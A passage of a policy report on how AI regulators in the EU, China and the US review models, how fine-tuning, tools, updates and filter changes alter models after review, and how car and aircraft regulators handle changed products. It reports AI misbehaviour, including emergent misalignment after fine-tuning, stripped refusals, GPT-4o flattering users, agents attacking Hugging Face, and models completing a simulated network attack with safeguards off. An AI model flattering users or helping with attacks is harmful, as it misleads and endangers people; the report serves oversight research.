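The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and AI systems. Since 2 August 2025, a company that places a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to document it, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it exceeds the Act's compute threshold.

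Such a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but can launch without waiting for a reply. Developers that signed the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also agreed to give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards around the time of release. The office does not have to approve the report.

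The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So the Union can stop a model even though it does not require permission to release one.

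As in the 2021 proposal, the rules for AI systems depend on their intended purpose, with heavy duties for "high-risk" purposes such as ranking job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements.

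For most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring and education, the provider makes this assessment itself, which is closer to self-certification than to a licence. An independent body must assess some biometric systems and many products that European safety law already covers. If a supplier sold the hospital's dose checker, for instance, the checker would probably be a medical device that needed independent assessment. The hospital would also have duties as the user, such as assigning trained staff to oversee the system, but would not need an AI licence. National authorities can order a dangerous system off the market.

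The Commission can now act against a frontier model, but the Act does not yet require a conformity assessment for a hiring system built on that model. Lawmakers had planned to apply the high-risk requirements to listed uses, such as hiring, in August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. Amendments in 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The split also leaves some uses between the two. The coding agent from the earlier example could delete a customer's records, but wide permissions alone do not make it high-risk. It would need an assessment only if its intended purpose fell into a listed category, such as a safety component of a power grid. The public chatbot has to tell people they are dealing with a machine, but ordinary conversation does not make it high-risk. For both, the model's developer does most of the safety work the Act requires.

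### Filing and registration in China

China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include general chatbots. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover most laboratory testing or a tool used only by a hospital's own doctors.

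A company applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, which makes the final decision. The process is called "filing" but works much like prior approval. Baidu limited its Ernie Bot to selected users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after the authorities cleared the first group of services.

The applicant must show where its training data came from and how the service handles forbidden content. A 2024 technical document from a national standards committee gives the main tests. The applicant needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate ones, which prevents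 a chatbot that refuses everything from passing.

These criteria are unusually concrete, and a developer can run the tests before applying. But they mainly cover the service's output. The risks they address include discrimination, privacy violations and content that threatens the political system. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks, the ability that the American framework tests for.

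An application that directly calls a filed model, for example over the internet, can use a lighter procedure called registration, which local offices handle. The application must show users which filed model it relies on. The 2024 document also told companies that build a service on someone else's foundation model to choose one already on file. The authority can therefore rely on its earlier review instead of examining the same model in every application.

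The Cyberspace Administration reported that it had filed 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, while local offices had registered 105 applications in 2024. Registration, the lighter route, was still less common than filing. These figures show that an authority can process hundreds of services a year, but they don't measure how thorough the reviews are.

If a service breaks the rules, the authorities can order corrections or suspend it. They have less control over open weights, because a filing covers only the service, not what people abroad do with weights they download. A Chinese company can file a chatbot in China and publish the weights for others to run elsewhere, without the filters that helped the chatbot pass review.

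### Who examines what

| Regime | What the authority examines | Permission before release? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | The model, mainly its hacking ability | Not by law | Nobody, under the order itself |
| US export controls of June 2026 | The customer, and the risk of diversion | Yes, for access by foreign nationals | Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The company and its models | No | Commerce Department, for limited periods |
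| EU rules for models | The developer's tests, documents and safeguards | No | European Commission |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | The system in its intended purpose | An assessment, often by the provider itself | National authorities |
| China's filing | A public service and the model behind it | Yes, in practice | Cyberspace Administration |
| China's registration | An application that calls a filed model | Yes, by a lighter procedure | Cyberspace authorities |

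China comes closest to connecting a review of the model with a review of its uses, because a registered application builds on an earlier finding about the model. But the application can inherit evidence that the model refuses forbidden questions, which does little to show whether an agent can safely run commands. Europe requires developers to give information to the businesses that use their models, and requires many of those businesses to assess their own systems. This approach should suit a hiring tool better than a general review of the weights would, but there will be little experience to judge it by before 2028.

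American officials have focused on the model and its first customers, and the June shutdown showed how blunt that approach can be. De Mooy notes that universities, health systems and banks now depend on models that the government can switch off without published criteria. A hospital using Fable to draft notes would have lost the tool on a Friday evening because of concerns about hacking and foreign spies. An authority that had reviewed the hospital's use separately could have let it continue. Two weeks later, the annex of approved organisations allowed something similar, but only for Mythos and only for the organisations it listed.

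None of these regimes closely examines how several AI systems behave together. De Mooy warns that risk increasingly depends on which models call which other models, what tools they can reach and how a failure spreads. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a group of hundreds, and a test of one agent alone could have missed their group behavior.

Secrecy makes the American review the hardest to evaluate. Outsiders cannot tell whether the hacking threshold is too high or too low, how often a review has changed a model, or whether two companies with similar results received the same treatment. De Mooy counts about 100 organisations with early access, and there are no published criteria for joining them. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model assessments. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical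 in which officials give one political party early access before an election and refuse the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not check because the list and criteria are secret. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, so such a ban could deprive developers of a useful second opinion.

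Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing the exact tests could help developers train models to pass them, and publishing the results might show attackers what to try. But the government has long published the encryption strengths and chip speeds that bring a product under export controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy proposes doing the same for AI, and publishing yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

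## How much can fine-tuning, new tools and updates change a model?

A review describes a model as it was when it was tested. Afterwards, customers fine-tune it, connect it to tools and let it run for longer, while the developer retrains it and adjusts its filters. An earlier finding may survive one of these changes but not another. For example, if testers found that a model could break into a network but would refuse to help a criminal do so, a small update could remove the refusal without changing the model's ability to hack.

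### A little training, wide effects

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo much of the refusal training in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. A company that fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose therefore can't assume that the original safeguards still work.

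In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers did not mention. The altered model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave almost none. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control experiment in which Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course. Most of the wider effect disappeared, so it depended more on the code's apparent purpose than on the code itself.

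Emergent misalignment is a different fault from weakened refusals, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). A model with weakened refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, while a misaligned one may give bad advice in answer to an innocent question. An authority that repeated only its refusal tests could therefore miss emergent misalignment. The bad behaviour also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, and those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. For this reason, the paper measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and compares each altered model with one fine-tuned on similar but harmless data.

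Fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behavior. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, even when the change to the weights is tiny. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, with the cases concentrated among DeepSeek and Qwen models of more than 200 billion parameters. The effect was more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, so size accounts for about 45% of the variation in severity. The Llama model, with only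 70 billion parameters, doesn't fit this pattern well, perhaps because the training data differed or because "consistently" is a demanding standard. Two out of 12 is also a rough estimate, since the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 48% even if the 12 were a random sample of models.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training. They reproduced the effect, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier researchers had reported that a little corrective training quickly cured a misaligned model, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers.

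### Predicting, preventing and repairing the damage

An authority would benefit from knowing in advance which models are vulnerable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces emergent misalignment to a pattern of internal activity that is present before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of training data all strengthen. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned behaviour from 27.7% to zero, while adding it to an untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its scores on particular questions afterwards.

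An authority might one day use such measurements to screen a model before anyone modifies it. The measurements can't yet replace tests of the modified model, because Rao and colleagues found that other internal signs, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, did not reliably track how models behaved.

Prevention looks more promising. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learned their new task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early prevented the misalignment and kept more than 90% of the gain on the task. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service often cannot see the intermediate versions. For them, training in smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. A developer could build both precautions into the service so the hospital group would not have to discover them itself.

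It is harder to judge whether a repair has worked. The Llama researchers tried to correct their damaged model by steering its internal activity towards honesty while it wrote. Two versions of the method raised its honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, above the original model's 56.3%, but 24.2% and 20.8% of its answers were still misaligned. Anyone who repeated only the honesty test would have concluded that the repaired model was better than the original.

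Other researchers have tried to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material about dangerous biology from the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, over ten times more than models protected by earlier methods. However, they could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt, so a search tool might restore much of what the filtering removed. The models were also far smaller than frontier models. Removing knowledge of one subject also would not stop a model from becoming hostile after training on bad code.

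The hospital's records are presumably much better than the deliberately bad data in most of these experiments, so its risk of emergent misalignment is probably lower. Its doctors can check whether the altered model still gets doses right. But they are unlikely to ask it about computer security or managing money, where a side effect could go unnoticed. To check those areas, the hospital would need the original developer's tests, or someone qualified to run similar ones.

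### The same weights with more time and better tools

A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed such improvements, along with cheap fine-tuning, in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. They covered tools, better instructions, software that organises a model's work, and methods that generate several answers and pick the best. Most of the techniques improved test results as much as training with five times the compute would have, and some as much as training with twenty times the compute. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one at the EU's threshold of 10^25, at least on the tasks the technique helped with.

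Running time matters more now that models work for many hours on a single task. On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether models can carry out a cyberattack without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy, unlike an earlier test, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

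| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least six of its 11 completed runs. AISI might then have reported that the model was unreliable at an attack it could finish every time with another day or two. A real attacker would be unlikely to stop early to save a few hundred dollars, so a certificate based on the shorter test would have badly understated what the model could do.

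Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed, might have succeeded with more time, more text to work with or different prompting. AISI also describes the results as a lower bound on the models' abilities.

An agent's access also affects what it can do. Because of a setup error, the models began with more access to the company's internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. They had no passwords and no internet connection. In its next version of the test, AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside. Comparing the two would show how much access alone changes the result for identical weights. That would be useful to anyone licensing the coding agent, because the software company decides what the agent can access and can widen that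 access in an afternoon.

Poor tools can make a model look weaker than it is. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 in exercises on biological threats. In two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the teams had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model. The results don't show how much, if at all, fixing the software would raise the scores. A reassuring finding about the weights could therefore become less reassuring if the tools later improve.

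Making a model faster can weaken human supervision of it without making it more capable. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have an optional fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An employee of the software company who can read a coding agent's commands at normal speed may fall behind in fast mode.

### An update that flattered its users

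A developer can change a model's behaviour for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April update made a model flatter users more. After a model's first long stage of training, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them using several signals, and trains it to produce answers that score higher. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial in isolation, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

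The update passed nearly every check:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none designed to measure flattery before a launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly about harm by malicious users, which was not the problem |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |

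OpenAI launched the update because it trusted users' reactions in the trial more than its experts' unease. The model was too agreeable, and the trial measured how pleased users were, so a larger trial would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

An outside authority would also have approved the update if it had required only tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and harmful requests. The Cruise crash exposed a similar gap, since the DMV's review had not covered what the car did after that kind of collision. Reviewers can add a test once they know about a fault, as OpenAI did for flattery. OpenAI also said it would treat problems of personality and reliability as reasons to block a launch, and would consider adding a trial stage for volunteers.

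OpenAI reversed the update quickly. It started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most people therefore had the faulty version for no more than four or five days.

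Nobody could have recalled open weights in this way, and even for ChatGPT, the quick recall limited the damage only because OpenAI was monitoring the model. The update had reached all users before the company recognised the problem. If OpenAI had limited the rollout to 1% of users that weekend, it would have exposed about 5 million weekly users instead of 500 million.

OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so an authority could not have relied on the developer's sense of which updates were important. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Small updates can also accumulate. Mowshowitz, who reviews each of Anthropic's safety reports, complains that dangerous abilities rise a little with every version while nobody has said what score would cross the next threshold. He thinks the latest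 increase probably did not matter much, but doubts that the method would give advance warning of one that does.

### One model behind several sets of safeguards

A developer can change what the public gets from a model by altering only its safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, as did the earlier pairs. A finding about what the weights can do applies to both products, but a finding about what the public can get a product to do applies only to the one that was tested.

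Users cannot easily tell a change in safeguards from a change in the model. When Fable 5 came back after the export controls of June 2026, many people thought it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside tester took a day to establish that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to a weaker fallback model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) identifies the fallback model as Claude Opus 4.8.

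According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests of the September version was on the fallback model. Approving Fable's weights would not have covered those failures, because different weights had produced the answers. An authority that certified Fable would also have to test the fallback model and ask to be told if Anthropic replaced it.

Filters can also hide a fault in the model behind them. The biosecurity group SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one version of OpenAI's model with different sets of safeguards. SecureBio asked for help in evading biological screening. The model always refused when every safeguard was in place, but an early variant rarely refused when the outer filters were switched off. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests under similar conditions.

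The new model had lost a protection that the old one had, and a test of the public product alone would have missed this. The public was safe as long as the filters worked, but if someone had stolen the weights or found a way round the filters, little would have stopped them from getting an answer. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request in the test, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The retest and repair took less than a month, which suggests that a narrow review of a specific change need not delay a launch for long.

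AISI also switched off the cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy tests. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public use. The results are a good guide to what someone could do if they had stolen the weights or completely defeated the safeguards. They are also relevant to what security professionals could do with the more permissive version that OpenAI allows them to use, although OpenAI still monitors these users.

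The tests don't show how often the public version would refuse, how soon OpenAI would notice an attack, or whether a company's security staff would stop it, since the simulated network had no such staff. AISI tested a pre-launch version, and Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told the Guardian it had tightened the safeguards for the release. Twelve successes in 12 runs also don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with an 80% success rate would have about a 7% chance of the same result.

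The public's safety then depends heavily on refusals. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold. But an attacker can discard the methods that fail and keep using one that works. Still, an attack on a network takes many steps, so a single answer does not complete a break-in, and monitoring may catch the attacker between steps. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, so two people can send the same request to the same weights and get different results.

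The better a model is at hacking, the more a change to its safeguards matters. A filter failure may have slight consequences on a model that cannot break into a protected network, but on GPT-6.2 Astra it may give the user a very capable attacker for $168. An authority therefore needs to know what a model can do with its filter off before it can judge a change to that filter.

### What training compute reveals

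Training compute, the basis of many legal thresholds, detects few of these changes. A common rule of thumb for the computing needed in training is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in total, takes about 1.3 × 10^18 operations (FLOP), roughly an eight-millionth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Yet fine-tuning on about that many examples was enough to make GPT-4o hostile.

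| Change | Earlier finding about dangerous abilities | Earlier finding about behaviour | Does training compute reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long further training run | Probably out of date | Probably out of date | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on a small data set | May hold, unless the data teach a dangerous skill | Needs new tests, including on unrelated subjects | No |
| More tools, access or running time | Holds only for the tools, access and time tested | Uncertain in the new setting | No |
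| An update to personality or helpfulness | Probably holds | Needs new tests and a cautious rollout | Rarely |
| Different filters or users | Holds if testers had switched the safeguards off | Holds only for the safeguards tested | No |

An authority can use compute to detect a large training run, but neither compute nor the size of the change to the weights is a reliable guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Very small changes to the weights have produced emergent misalignment. Comparing digital fingerprints would show that a file had changed, but the authority would have to test the model's behaviour to find out whether the change mattered.

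The evidence has gaps. Much of the recent work on emergent misalignment uses open models, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* lists its limited coverage of closed ones among its weaknesses. Zero Energy has so far tested models from only one company, and those models differ in their weights, so comparing them cannot show how much extra time or better tools alone would add. The fine-tuning experiments mostly tested models that answered questions without tools. But a business may well fine-tune a model, connect it to company records and let it act for hours. A fault that produces one bad answer in a conversation could then produce a long series of bad actions.

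## How do other industries decide when a changed product needs new approval?

Regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices have long had to deal with products that change after approval. Requiring a full review of every change would lead manufacturers to put off even safety fixes, but if no change needed one, a company could win approval for a safe design and then gradually turn it into a different one.

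### Software updates for approved cars

In the EU, a vehicle manufacturer must tell the approval authority about any change to the details in its approval file, and the authority decides how to handle it. Under the consolidated rules (European Union, 2024), a "revision" updates the file when the vehicle still complies and no test needs repeating. The authority grants an "extension" if it needs further tests, if the certificate itself changes, or if new legal requirements start to apply. If a change is too great for an extension, the manufacturer must apply for a new approval.

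This procedure suited cars that left the factory finished, but a modern car can receive new software years after it is sold. The main rule on such updates is *UN Regulation No 156*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), in force since January 2021. It also covers updates that a garage installs by cable.

The manufacturer needs a certificate for its update management system, meaning its procedures for planning, checking and recording updates. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can then extend it for another three (Intecs Solutions, 2021). Each vehicle type also needs its own approval under the regulation.

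An identification number called the RXSWIN links a car's software to its regulatory approval. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so R13-HSWIN identifies the software relevant to the car's braking approval, and R79SWIN does the same for steering. The software company itemis explains that the manufacturer must be able to show which software versions each number covers. For every update, the manufacturer must also assess whether the approval still holds or needs an extension.

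If a carmaker plans an update that changes the colours of the music screen, it can record why the change affects no approved system and release it. If an update makes the brakes respond sooner, the carmaker has to show the authority that the car still meets the braking rules and obtain an extension of the approval. The identification number for the braking software then changes, so an inspector can tell which approval applies to the car. The carmaker decides first whether an update affects an approved system, so the authority may never see one that was wrongly judged irrelevant unless it finds the mistake in an audit.

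An extension may not be enough for cars already on the road. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, pointed out that national registration law must also allow such updates. In 2026, UN experts were still discussing how to handle registered cars. Proposals on GlobalAutoRegs would separate the software versions of registered cars from those of new cars in some cases, and let manufacturers keep obtaining extensions after production ends. France also wanted to write the identification numbers into each relevant regulation, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) records that OICA, the international carmakers' association, doubted this would add much.

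European type approval had trouble with Volkswagen's diesel software before Regulation No. 156 existed. The European Commission (2016) acknowledged that the approval system was harshly criticised after Volkswagen was found to have manipulated emissions for several years. Germany's vehicle authority then cleared a software update to fix the affected cars, but the new software fully reduced emissions only between 15 and 33 °C. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was also a defeat device, and that a carmaker could not justify one that operated for most of the year. The ruling applied even though Volkswagen had installed the software after selling the cars. An identification number would have shown which software a car was running, but not how that software affected emissions in cold weather.

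The comparison with AI is weakest where the regulation links software to a particular function. A carmaker knows which control unit operates the brakes, but nobody can identify separate parts of a model's weights that handle medicine, code or refusals. When Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, its answers to unrelated questions changed too. A developer could number every version of a model, but could not assume that a coding update affected only coding.

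### When a second company finishes the vehicle

Many vans leave their first factory as little more than a cab and a chassis, and another company turns them into ambulances or motorhomes. Under EU multi-stage type approval, each manufacturer is responsible for the parts it makes or adds. The second company is not responsible for parts approved at an earlier stage unless it changes them so much that the earlier approval is no longer valid.

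If an ambulance builder adds 900 kilograms of equipment, for example, it has to show that the brakes still meet the rules at the new weight, but it doesn't have to repeat tests that the extra weight doesn't affect. The authority decides whether to approve the builder's stage of the work, and must make sure that the companies have arranged to exchange the necessary documents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) requires the final manufacturer to give repairers information about its own stage and a link to the earlier ones after the sale.

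Software updates now complicate this division of responsibility. The van's original maker may update the stability control in a way that suits the bare van but not a tall, heavy ambulance built from it. UN experts held workshops on how their cybersecurity rule applies to vehicles built in stages, according to a September 2025 session report on GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists a March 2026 OICA paper on managing software updates for these vehicles.

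A hospital group that fine-tunes a model is in much the same position as the ambulance builder. But a van maker can publish limits, such as a maximum weight on each axle, and a converter that stays within them can be fairly confident the original approval still holds. No developer can yet give a comparable limit for fine-tuning. A limit on the amount of training data would not work, because ten harmful examples were enough to undo much of the refusal training in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

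### The changed-product rule for aircraft

By 2000, manufacturers were designing fewer completely new aircraft and making more repeated changes to old designs, according to FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. A 2013 FAA document of the same title later explained that small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original aircraft. The agency wanted changed aircraft to meet its latest safety standards as far as practicable, without certifying each one from scratch.

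The FAA sorts aircraft design changes by their extent. Under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2000), a manufacturer needs a new type certificate for a "substantial" change, which is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again. For a "significant" change, the manufacturer can amend the existing certificate, but the change and the areas it affects must normally meet current standards. A change that is not significant can meet older standards.

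eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* gives the tests for significance. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider the change together with all relevant earlier ones. Even after a significant change, older standards can apply to parts that the change does not affect. They can also apply where the FAA finds that a newer standard would add little to safety or be impractical.

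Companies other than the original manufacturer can modify an aircraft under a supplemental type certificate, which covers only the modification. The changed product rule determines which safety standards apply here too. If an owner wants several modifications that can each be installed on their own, the installer must check that they are compatible, according to FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), written mainly by industry experts. If one modification works only with another, the applicant must have the combination evaluated as a single change. Modifications made under supplemental certificates can be large. The committee found several that raised the engine power of small aircraft by 73% to 188% over the original design.

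### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and exposed a gap in the changed-product rule. The MAX was the 12th derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, according to the House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes. Boeing listed 201 significant differences from the previous generation. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down.

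In July 2012 the FAA found that the 737 MAX was a significant change, so current standards applied unless Boeing qualified for an exception. One exception let Boeing keep an older style of cockpit warning instead of a modern system that helps pilots decide which of several alarms to deal with first. The FAA accepted that the modern system would be impractical and too expensive. Some experts believe the modern system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

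Experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA then examined how the FAA had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed-product rule. It also found that the rule worked for individual changes but did not adequately address accumulated changes, interactions between systems or pilots' responses.

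MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had not changed this sensor, and its changes elsewhere did not affect it, so the sensor fell outside the review. The rule covered changed areas and anything those changes might affect, but not unchanged parts that might affect how a change worked. Early evidence from both crashes pointed to an interaction between the sensor and MCAS.

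Boeing also changed MCAS during development. It first designed the system for high-speed turns, then adapted it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive. Boeing submitted its evidence one change at a time, and several of its failure analyses covered subsystems rather than the whole aircraft. Nobody could have checked every combination separately, since 201 changes form 20,100 pairs. The review recommended assuming that a change affects the whole aircraft until the applicant shows otherwise.

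Boeing also had a financial reason to make the MAX seem familiar. If the FAA had required pilots to train for it in a simulator, Boeing would have had to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft, or $200 million for the 200 on firm order. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, although under FAA guidance, pilots were expected to respond within four. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the result.

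The finished aircraft did not match the approved design because a software fault disabled a sensor warning on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017 but planned to wait until 2020 to correct it.

Experts disagree about whether a new type certificate would have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported that all the experts it asked thought a new certificate would not have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing avoid many newer safety rules. A new certificate would probably have meant modern cockpit warnings, but it would not by itself have guaranteed that anyone tested how pilots responded to MCAS when a sensor was faulty.

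### Reform of the rule

Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors, and the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The next month, Congress ordered the agency to improve its process for certifying changed aircraft. In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), six aviation authorities proposed that officials decide whether an aircraft needs a new certificate by comparing it with the originally certified design. A manufacturer could use a later version for the comparison only if that entire version had met the standards in force at the time of its approval. Congress had also asked whether certificates should become impossible to amend after a fixed age. The research organisation MITRE advised against an age limit, and the authorities reached a similar conclusion.

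The industry-led committee proposed a more objective test in 2024. A large aeroplane would need a new certificate if it met at least three of five conditions:

- a new basic layout or type of construction;
- a large change in the airframe, such as a fuselage more than 40% longer or a wing area more than 30% greater;
- accumulated changes that extensively affect critical systems or the way pilots interact with them;
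- an engine that works on a different principle;
- an increase of more than 45% in thrust or maximum take-off weight.

The committee also said that smaller changes should be added together when deciding whether a change is significant. If a manufacturer raises an aircraft's maximum weight by 9% and later by another 10%, the FAA should consider the full 19%, even though neither step exceeds the 10% that the committee describes as the historical threshold for significance.

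Even this test might not have required a new certificate for the MAX. One unnamed airliner among the committee's examples closely resembles the MAX, including its new fly-by-wire spoilers. It has a 41% longer fuselage, 40% more wing area, 109% more thrust and 66% more weight than its reference design. But it meets only two of the five conditions, because the committee judged that its systems had evolved without a new architecture. The most dangerous change to the MAX was in its systems, so better analysis of what a change affects could matter more than a stricter threshold for a new certificate.

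The committee generally opposed using a reference design different from the version being changed. It warned that manufacturers might avoid useful improvements, and asked for a five-year transition and exceptions for safety improvements. Aviation Week's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reported that the FAA aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025, but the old rule was still in force in August 2026. FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* made 27 further recommendations in July 2026, including a method for repeatedly checking which areas a change affects.

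Although the analysis of the MAX fell short, aircraft engineers can trace which systems use a sensor's signal. Researchers have no equivalent diagram for the weights of a frontier model. An authority could assume that every change affects the whole model, but a developer would find it much harder to prove that some abilities had stayed the same. Aviation also moves far more slowly. An application to change an airliner stays valid for five years, while AI companies, as Castro notes, often develop a model in months.

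### Approving future changes to medical devices

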